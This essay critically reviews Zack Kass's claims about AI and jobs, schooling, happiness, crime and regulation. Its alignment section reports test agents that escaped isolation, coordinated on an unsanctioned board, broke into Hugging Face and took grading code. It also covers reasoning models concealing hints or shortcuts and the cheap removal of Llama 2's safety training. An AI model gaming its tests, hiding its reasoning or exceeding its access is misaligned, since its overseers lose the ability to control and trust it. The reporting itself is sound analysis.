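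The Yale Budget Lab, in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), used the government's monthly household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. The mix was changing only slightly faster than in the early years of the internet, and the shift had begun before ChatGPT. *The First Rung Problem* (2026), a policy brief, presents the two results together. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations in Denmark to official records and found almost no effect on hours or pay.

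These findings can all be true. People in their early twenties with jobs highly exposed to AI are a small part of the workforce, so a survey of the whole economy could easily miss what was happening to them. All three studies also measured the effects of AI models much weaker than today's.

Kass has a fair point that executives who overhired now have every reason to blame AI for layoffs. He gave Taha the example of the payments company Block, which he said had grown to 30,000 employees, though it peaked at about 13,000. But a company that stops hiring juniors doesn't have to announce anything, so his point explains little of what the Stanford economists found.

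Forecasters have mostly shared his calm. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public what they expected by 2030. The median answer in every group was economic growth of 2.5% a year and a small decline in the share of people in the labor force, in line with an ageing population. Economists put the chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress at only 14%. The survey closed in February 2026, before the year's major mathematical proofs, and economists might well give a higher number now.

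Speed matters because people need time to change jobs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model workers who lose their jobs to AI and must look for work in other occupations. In their modest scenario, unemployment rises by only about a tenth of a percentage point by 2030, but they also consider a substantial and an extreme scenario. Kass's three outcomes describe how much work society automates, but not how fast. His strongest reason for confidence is that new kinds of work keep appearing. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace notes that 60% of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, but that change took 78 years.

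Kass does worry about what he calls the apprenticeship problem. Junior lawyers, consultants and bankers used to learn their trade by doing grunt work, sometimes for 100 hours a week, and AI now does much of it. He compares them with hotel managers, who run hotels well because most have done every job in the building. He expects that in 20 years many firms will have leaders who never did the junior work. The Stanford findings suggest a worse version, in which firms hire too few juniors to have enough experienced people later.

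### Who gets the gains

Kass gave Jorgenson three scenarios for the next 25 years. In the best, people discover that they no longer need to work for money and are content to be parents or painters, though he thinks this will take 50 or 100 years. In the most likely, they lose some of their sense of purpose but put up with it, because doctors can cure terrible diseases and the streets are safer. In the worst, which he gives about a 10% chance, wealth and power concentrate so fast that there is a class war or an uprising against the state.

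Kass blames the worst case on identity displacement, but the people he describes are angry about money. In the same conversation, he said the cost of living was driving young men toward extremists. If that is right, the economic problem he plays down is the most likely cause of the unrest he fears.

Kass also said that he and Nouriel Roubini, an economist famous for predicting the 2008 crash, had written a paper on the best case, and that Roubini expects 80% unemployment and 20% annual growth in 2060. No paper under both names seems to be public. Roubini himself forecasts 10% growth by 2050, as Jason Ma reported in *‘Dr. Doom’ Nouriel Roubini says we’re headed for universal basic income* (2026). At 10% growth an economy doubles about every seven years, compared with about every four at 20%. Roubini also expects the government either to tax the winners and pay everyone a basic income or to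 take over part of the big technology firms.

Kass's reply on distribution is mostly about prices. He told Taha he was tired of discussing the future of work, because a job is little comfort to a graduate who must work until 80 to afford a house like their parents'. He argues that most of the anger will go away if housing, healthcare and education become cheap. But someone with no wage can't pay even a low rent. He also expects people to resent the taxes needed for a basic income. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Former OpenAI Lead Zack Kass*, he imagined them asking why they still paid half their income to a state when technology had delivered what it promised.

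The history is less encouraging than he suggests. He writes that textile mills destroyed the weavers' craft but made clothing cheap, and that automation has raised living standards over time. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) estimates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later, after many of the weavers had died. Other historians think wages started rising earlier, so the length of the delay is disputed.

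Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, in *Power and Progress* (2023), argue that wages caught up because new technology began to create work as well as replace it, and because workers gained unions and the vote. Their argument applies to Kass, since he expects cheap technology to spread the gains and regards organized labor as an obstacle to that technology. None of these writers was responding to him, however. Acemoglu and Johnson were criticizing the general belief that productivity benefits everyone, and Allen was writing about Britain.

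### What patients wanted from his father

Kass's answer to what people will be good for comes from his father, a Santa Barbara oncologist with 40 years of practice. Kass told the Super Data Science Podcast that he had been ready to abandon the book when he went to see his father receive a lifetime achievement award. He expected to hear about his father's brilliance, but a patient said she had seen three oncologists who all gave her the same prognosis and recommended the same treatment. She chose Kass's father because of how he made her feel, and said bedside manner was now the product rather than a feature.

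Kass reasoned that if even oncology could "cognitively commoditize", any profession could, and people would then compete on courage, compassion, humor and wisdom. He had noticed a similar change among wealth managers and real estate agents. In 1995, he says, clients hired them to make more money, but now they fire wealth managers for not picking up the phone and choose agents they enjoy spending a weekend with.

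The story is moving, but the three oncologists probably agreed because they followed the same treatment guidelines, which committees of doctors write. Kass also says breast cancer survival rose from 35% to 90% during his father's career, although the American five-year rate was already close to 80% in the mid-1980s.

The economics are less encouraging than Kass's story. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue, about work in general rather than Kass, that AI will change the value of human expertise as well as the number of jobs. In their framework, pay tends to rise when machines take over the easy parts of a job and to fall when they take over the expert parts, because more people can then do what is left. If medical knowledge were free and doctors were paid for their kindness, they would be competing with nurses, counsellors and anyone else who is kind. Patients might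 be better off, but oncologists would probably earn less.

People may not always be better than AI at seeming to care. In a 2023 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, John Ayers and colleagues had health professionals compare ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from an online forum with answers from doctors. The health professionals preferred ChatGPT's answers in 79% of comparisons and rated them empathetic far more often. A doctor may show more empathy at a bedside than when busy and typing to a stranger, but the study is a reason not to assume that AI can't compete with people on empathy.

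### The intellectual K-curve

If knowledge becomes easy to get, schools need another purpose. Kass calls the chapter on education the best in the book. It builds on his intellectual K-curve, the claim that the same technology lets motivated people learn far more and unmotivated people far less, like the two arms of a K. In a section named after the film *Idiocracy*, he argues that people can now get by without thinking, just as most drivers no longer use a gearstick. He thinks that freedom is worth celebrating, but he also wants schools to bring back some "virtuous friction", such as learning to read well.

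American test scores fit the lower arm. Since about 2013, the weakest pupils' scores have fallen much further than the strongest pupils'. That timing also supports Kass's point that the trouble started before ChatGPT. The evidence for the upper arm is weaker. Kass says that Generation Z has nearly "a standard deviation" more geniuses, but he gives no source, and a standard deviation measures how spread out a group is, not how many geniuses it has.

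Kass is probably wrong that getting an education depends on how badly people want it and not on their parents' money. In *Democratizing Education?* (2015), John Hansen and Justin Reich studied Americans across 68 free online courses from Harvard and MIT. The students tended to live in richer neighborhoods than average, and teenagers with well-educated parents were more likely to finish. Kass himself gives the example of the musician Jacob Collier, who he says taught himself on YouTube, but Collier's mother taught at the Royal Academy of Music and he went to a specialist music school.

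How students use AI matters too. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), gave nearly a thousand Turkish high school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, then 17% worse on an exam they took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

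A Stanford review in November 2026 found the same general pattern, Education Week reported in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work, but neither use helped consistently. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. In September, New York City had already restricted students' use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles had restricted it for all students. These restrictions seem a reasonable precaution against chatbots that do the homework, though they may also keep out good AI tutors.

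### Three kinds of school

Kass wants children to learn how to learn. Playing the piano matters less to him than finding out what it takes to master something. Teaching pupils to plan and check their own work does have good evidence behind it. But he also says that reading music helps people read other languages, and skills rarely transfer that far. The teacher, he thinks, should stop being the smartest person in the room and become a guide who makes children want to explore. He offers three models:

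- **Success Academy**, a network of charter schools in New York that Eva Moskowitz founded, holds parents, teachers and pupils strictly to account.
- **Alpha School**, a private chain that Mackenzie Price co-founded in Texas, gives children two hours a day of lessons on a screen, at their own pace. Adults it calls guides spend the rest of the day on sport and life skills.
- **Waldorf schools** follow Rudolf Steiner, who thought industrial education destroyed a child's soul. Kass's wife teaches at one.

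The evidence is strongest for Success Academy. It admits pupils by lottery, which let Rebecca Unterman compare winners with losers in *An Early Look at the Effects of Success Academy Charter Schools* (2017). The winners scored higher on state tests. Both groups had parents keen enough to apply, so parental ambition can't explain the difference. But many pupils leave, and the network does not fill empty places in the later grades. Of 73 first-graders who started in 2006, only 16 graduated with the first class in 2018. Its methods would be hard to extend to children whose families can't keep up with its demands. Kass says it may be the country's largest public school system, but it has roughly 22,000 pupils, while New York's district has more than 800,000.

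Alpha publishes impressive scores, but no independent controlled study seems to exist. Most of its campuses charge $40,000 a year or more, and pupils whose families can afford that would probably do well in many schools. Pennsylvania refused to approve a related online charter school in 2025, calling its AI teaching model untested. Kass, a friend of Price, admits that Alpha has a higher dropout rate than other schools.

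Most studies of Waldorf schools are small, and it is hard to separate the effects of the teaching from those of the kind of parents who choose it. Sebastian Suggate and colleagues found in 2013 that New Zealand children who began reading at seven, many of them in Waldorf schools, had caught up with early readers by about eleven. This is reassuring about learning to read late, but it doesn't show that the schools do better overall.

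The three models also conflict, so a parent who wanted to follow Kass's advice would still have to choose among them. Waldorf keeps young children away from the screens that Alpha uses to teach them. Success Academy is known for drilling its pupils for tests, though Kass complains that schools make children pass "gates of knowledge".

### Going outside

The four principles in the book's last chapter are to go outside, learn how to learn, be human and lead with optimism. In some copies, Kass also advises readers to anchor themselves to their values and adapt their methods. He bases this advice on the happiness function, his name for what he says has always made people happy: time with family, friends and community, ideally outdoors.

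Kass cites the Harvard Study of Adult Development, which has followed a group of men since 1938 and found that close relationships predict a happy old age better than money or fame. He goes too far in saying that nothing else matters. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that for most Americans happiness keeps rising with income.

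Kass expects AI to give people more time for the things that make them happy. He told Info-Tech Research Group that the working week had fallen from 57 hours in 1960 to 45, and that Japan had passed a four-day-week law. But American factory workers averaged about 40 hours in 1960, and Tokyo's city government, not Japan, offered the four-day week, to its own staff. His better evidence counts against his expectation. When people tell him they will always have to work more, he asks to see their screen time, and many are too ashamed to show him. If people already spend their spare hours on their phones, more spare hours may not make them happier.

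Kass cites Japan and South Korea as a warning of where this leads. He says they are two of the richest nations and "basically the two most miserable", because of their devices. The 2025 *World Happiness Report*, which ranks countries by how people rate their own lives, placed Japan 55th and South Korea 58th out of 147, well above Afghanistan, which came last. Both ranks are low for rich countries, and South Korea has the highest suicide rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich nations. Screens are also a doubtful explanation, because DataReportal's 2024 survey of internet users found that the Japanese spent under four hours a day online, the least of any country it covered.

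## The risks he fears and the rules he wants

Kass worries about AI, despite his reputation as a cheerleader for it. After he gave Business Insider a glowing forecast in 2024, Al-Sibai, in *Former OpenAI Exec Predicts AI Could Be Last Thing Humans Ever Invent*, called him "something of a self-appointed PR agent" for the technology. But Kass told Taha that he has stopped using the word "optimist" and now considers himself a realist.

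In the book, Kass lists five risks of AI: misaligned superintelligence (a machine far more capable than people, with the wrong goals), bad actors empowered by AI, idiocracy, dehumanization and identity displacement. He sets four conditions for a good outcome: access to resources, explainability, alignment and safety, and governance. Misaligned superintelligence comes first on his list of risks, but in interviews he says much more about bad actors.

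### "Pretty good at alignment"

Kass told McKinsey that "we've actually proven that we're pretty good at alignment." He thinks the hard part is that there is "no North Star", because people disagree about what an AI should value. An AI aligned with one religion or government is misaligned with another, so he expects AIs with different values to compete.

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) shows that the North Star problem is real. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and collected about 40 million decisions. Most wanted to save more lives over fewer, and humans over animals. But people in East Asian countries had a much weaker preference for saving the young over the old, so a carmaker selling in both Tokyo and Paris could not please everyone.

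Alignment requires both choosing values and finding a reliable way to give them to a machine, as Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Kass treats the second, technical problem as mostly settled. If he is wrong, agreeing on values would not be enough to align AI.

Events in July 2026 suggest that he is wrong. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research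 computers and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

A lack of shared values does not explain this. OpenAI certainly didn't want software to break into another company's computers to find out how its test was marked, and hardly anyone else would, whatever their religion or politics.

Paul Christiano is as well placed as anyone to judge how alignment is going, because he pioneered training AI on human feedback, which helped turn an older model into ChatGPT. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The Hugging Face agents fit that description, though their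 behavior doesn't show that an AI would try to take over.

Kass does have some support. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's best guess was that this was correct, though it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR based its guess mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training, so the reassurance gets weaker as models improve, which Kass expects them to do very quickly.

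Kass doesn't explain how a developer could tell a model with good values from one that has learned to pass the tests. Until someone can, "proven" is too strong a word. But he is right that better technical alignment would make the North Star problem more urgent, because a dictator could also use an AI that reliably does what its user wants.

Kass is impatient with "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity or do something about as bad. He thinks it makes the danger too abstract and would rather ask whether one individual can now steal hundreds of millions of dollars. When people ask him whether AI will kill everyone, he says no. He told Taha that "there's no real scientific basis to that argument", presumably meaning the argument that it will.

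His question about theft is more useful to a company's board, but it concerns a different danger. In Digital Disruption's *Ex-OpenAI Lead Zack Kass*, the host asked whether technology could get so far beyond human control that a mistake would have runaway consequences. Kass replied, "Frankly, the answer is yes," and immediately began talking about people with bad intentions.

### Systems that work for unknown reasons

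Kass also fears AI that works well for reasons nobody understands. He compares it to *Soylent Green*, a 1973 film in which a hungry population lives on a mysterious food that turns out to be made from human corpses. A society that relied on opaque models, he told McKinsey, could one day realize that everything was "working for the wrong reasons". He wants models to be explainable, and he thinks people will get such models if they insist on them.

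Kass hopes that machines will be easier to understand than people. He told Digital Disruption that a person may dislike you because you remind them of a school friend who betrayed them, and will never admit it, whereas a machine could give its reasons. He would therefore let AI decide small claims, though not criminal cases. He also gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan without saying why, but American law has entitled applicants to specific reasons since the 1970s.

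The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

Pressure on a model's explanations can make them less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

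Researchers can instead study the network itself, in a field called interpretability. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was shifting from trying to explain neural networks fully, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. The transparent models that Kass wants don't exist, so a law requiring them would either ban today's best models or allow explanations that nobody could check.

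He may also be asking for more than people need. Scientists still debate how general anesthetics work, yet Kass told the Super Data Science Podcast that nobody would want to go back to a world without anesthesia. Patients accept it because doctors have tested it thoroughly. Testing could also lead people to accept AI, but only if models behave in use as they did in the test. They might not, because a model, unlike a drug, may well recognize that it is being tested.

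### AI companions

What the book calls dehumanization seems closest to the "actual dystopia" Kass described to Jorgenson, in which people forget that they need each other. In the film *Her*, a lonely man falls in love with an AI and is heartbroken to learn that it loves hundreds of others. Kass finds this reassuring because the man still wants something real. In a truly dystopian version, he said, the man would know he was in love with a machine and not care.

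Kass expects unhappiness to drive people back to each other, as he thinks it is already driving teenagers away from social media. But AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner, may not make people unhappy enough for that to happen. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person did.

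The longer-term evidence is more worrying. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used a chatbot most each day were lonelier and spent less time with others, although this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. If an AI companion eases loneliness, its user has less reason to make friends, and the correction Kass expects may never happen.

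### The nine percent

Kass told McKinsey that he worries most about bad actors, meaning individuals and small groups rather than states or "James Bond villains". He divides humanity into Agent Heroes, who mean well, Agent Zeros, who do nothing, and Agent Neros, who are ill-intentioned. He puts the Neros at about 9% of people.

He cites no study for the split. On Digital Disruption he broke the 9% down into 4% who are psychopaths and 4% or 5% who benefit from crime. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (2021), combined earlier studies and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. The estimate fell to 1.2% when they included only studies using the checklist that many researchers consider the best measure. Many psychopaths never commit a serious crime. His figure for people who benefit from crime looks like a guess.

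The exact share of people who do harm doesn't matter much, because how much harm each person can do is more important. If 9% of a city's million people, or 90,000, each steal $100 a year, they take $9 million in total. If the true share were 1%, the total would be $1 million. But if AI let just ten of these thieves steal $10 million each, the city would lose another $100 million with no increase in the number of thieves.

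Reports from 2026 mostly support Kass's view. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com wrote in *Double Trouble* (2026) that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches.

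The British agency also said that the attacks were faster and cheaper rather than new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This supports Kass's claim in GRIP's *Zack Kass on today’s AI-driven renaissance* that the way to fight cybercrime is to build better technology for fighting it. But his picture of the lone criminal does not fit the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October, which the FBI blamed on North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026).

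The British agency found that some attackers were using cheap open models. Kass welcomes such models, and he has a good reason for wanting people to run AI on their own machines. He told Taha that he fears a future in which one company's agent makes everyone's purchases. To prevent this, he wants each person to have an open-source agent that works only for them. But such an agent would also be useful to a thief. Kass admitted on the Super Data Science Podcast that psychopathic people "are going to be able to do more", and he did not say how to prevent it.

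Open models are hard to police. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but nobody can do that once the customer has downloaded the model. Built-in safeguards don't help much, because users can remove them. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish spent less than $200 to remove most of the safety training from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2. Developers could still release most models openly and hold back any that gave real help with, say, biological weapons, but Kass does not suggest where to draw that line.

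### Harsh punishment

Kass relies on punishment instead. "Exceptional punishment is terrifying, and it works," he told GRIP, because most criminals weigh the risks. He praised a Florida law that, as he describes it, lets the state extradite people who use technology to steal from the elderly, with sentences of up to 25 years. Criminologists are more doubtful that harsh sentences deter crime. Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the likelihood of getting caught deters people much more than a long sentence does, and a scammer in Myanmar has little reason to expect that Florida will catch him.

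On Digital Disruption he went further and said that tolerance for this kind of crime should end. He admires Singapore and Japan, and claimed that Japan puts people who show signs of psychopathy in institutions, which hold 200 of every 100,000 Japanese, compared with two of every 100,000 Americans. Japan does have an unusual number of psychiatric beds, but most of the patients have schizophrenia or dementia. America is hardly lenient, since it imprisons more than ten times as many people per head as Japan. (Kass also suggested editing psychopathy out of the gene pool, which he called one of his "crazy hot takes".)

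He acknowledges that such a system would sometimes punish innocent people and says he would be willing to tolerate that. It could punish many of them. If 4% of people are psychopaths, a group of 1,000 would include 40. A test for psychopathy that is 95% accurate would correctly flag 38 of them and wrongly flag 48 of the other 960 people, so more than half of those flagged would be innocent.

### Who should answer for a model

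Kass opposes holding AI developers liable for what people do with their models. He told Taha that the European Union's AI Act makes them liable, and that it frightens people away from building open models and has left Europe without a serious lab. He exaggerates, because the act works mainly through duties and fines rather than lawsuits by victims, and it exempts open models from some duties unless they are very powerful. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Europe was also behind in AI before the act existed.

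Kass would hold users of AI responsible, as he would users of chemicals. He mentions the Erin Brockovich case as an example of the opposite approach, but the defendant was a utility that had polluted groundwater with a chemical it used, so the case illustrates his own rule. The rule makes sense for fraud. It is less helpful when no user intended any harm, as with the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's test. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

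Kass does not apply his rule to social media either. He told Taha that, as far as he was concerned, Mark Zuckerberg could be tried in The Hague for what Instagram does to children.

Kass told Jorgenson, "I'm not a libertarian." He admires how China leaves developers fairly free but directs how schools and hospitals use AI, though he says he prefers American freedoms. He distrusts national politicians and urges people to pay attention to local ones, who can build parks, bike lanes and housing. He told Jorgenson that he would run for mayor of Santa Barbara in five years, but told Taha that he did not want to go into politics. His advice to follow local politics makes sense for parks and housing, but a city council cannot inspect OpenAI's models or stop someone abroad from making a bioweapon.

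Kass told GRIP that his greatest fear is that "we sleepwalk into a future we didn't choose". Yet in his interviews with GRIP, McKinsey, Taha and Digital Disruption, he does not call for licenses for powerful models, compulsory testing before release, a pause in development or an international treaty. He told McKinsey that there was too little international discussion of what individuals could do with AI, but he did not say what governments should agree on.

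Some people think firmer limits are essential. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who put the odds of doom above 95%, want a worldwide and indefinite ban on frontier AI research, according to Arc. If they are even partly right, punishing the culprit afterwards is no use, because some disasters leave no chance to learn from them. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim wrote of the "immense urgency of regulating AI" but expected Congress to fail to pass the bill. The Democrats then won both houses in November, which has made strong legislation more likely.

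Kass is closer to those who want fewer rules. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI start-ups, argues that states should punish harmful uses such as fraud and leave the national market to Congress, because a patchwork of state laws would burden small companies. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, also warned in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that regulation could entrench the biggest firms. Kass makes much the same complaint when he says OpenAI and Anthropic want "cartel-like policy". Even Google asks for a little more regulation than he does. Its executive Kent Walker told Lawfare he wanted "light-touch regulation" with national standards.

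Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI plan, opposes most regulation because he fears it would lock in a bad arrangement. But he also told 80,000 Hours that some technological revolutions have gone badly for people, a point Kass's history leaves out. His example was farming, which he said left people worse off than they had been as hunter-gatherers.
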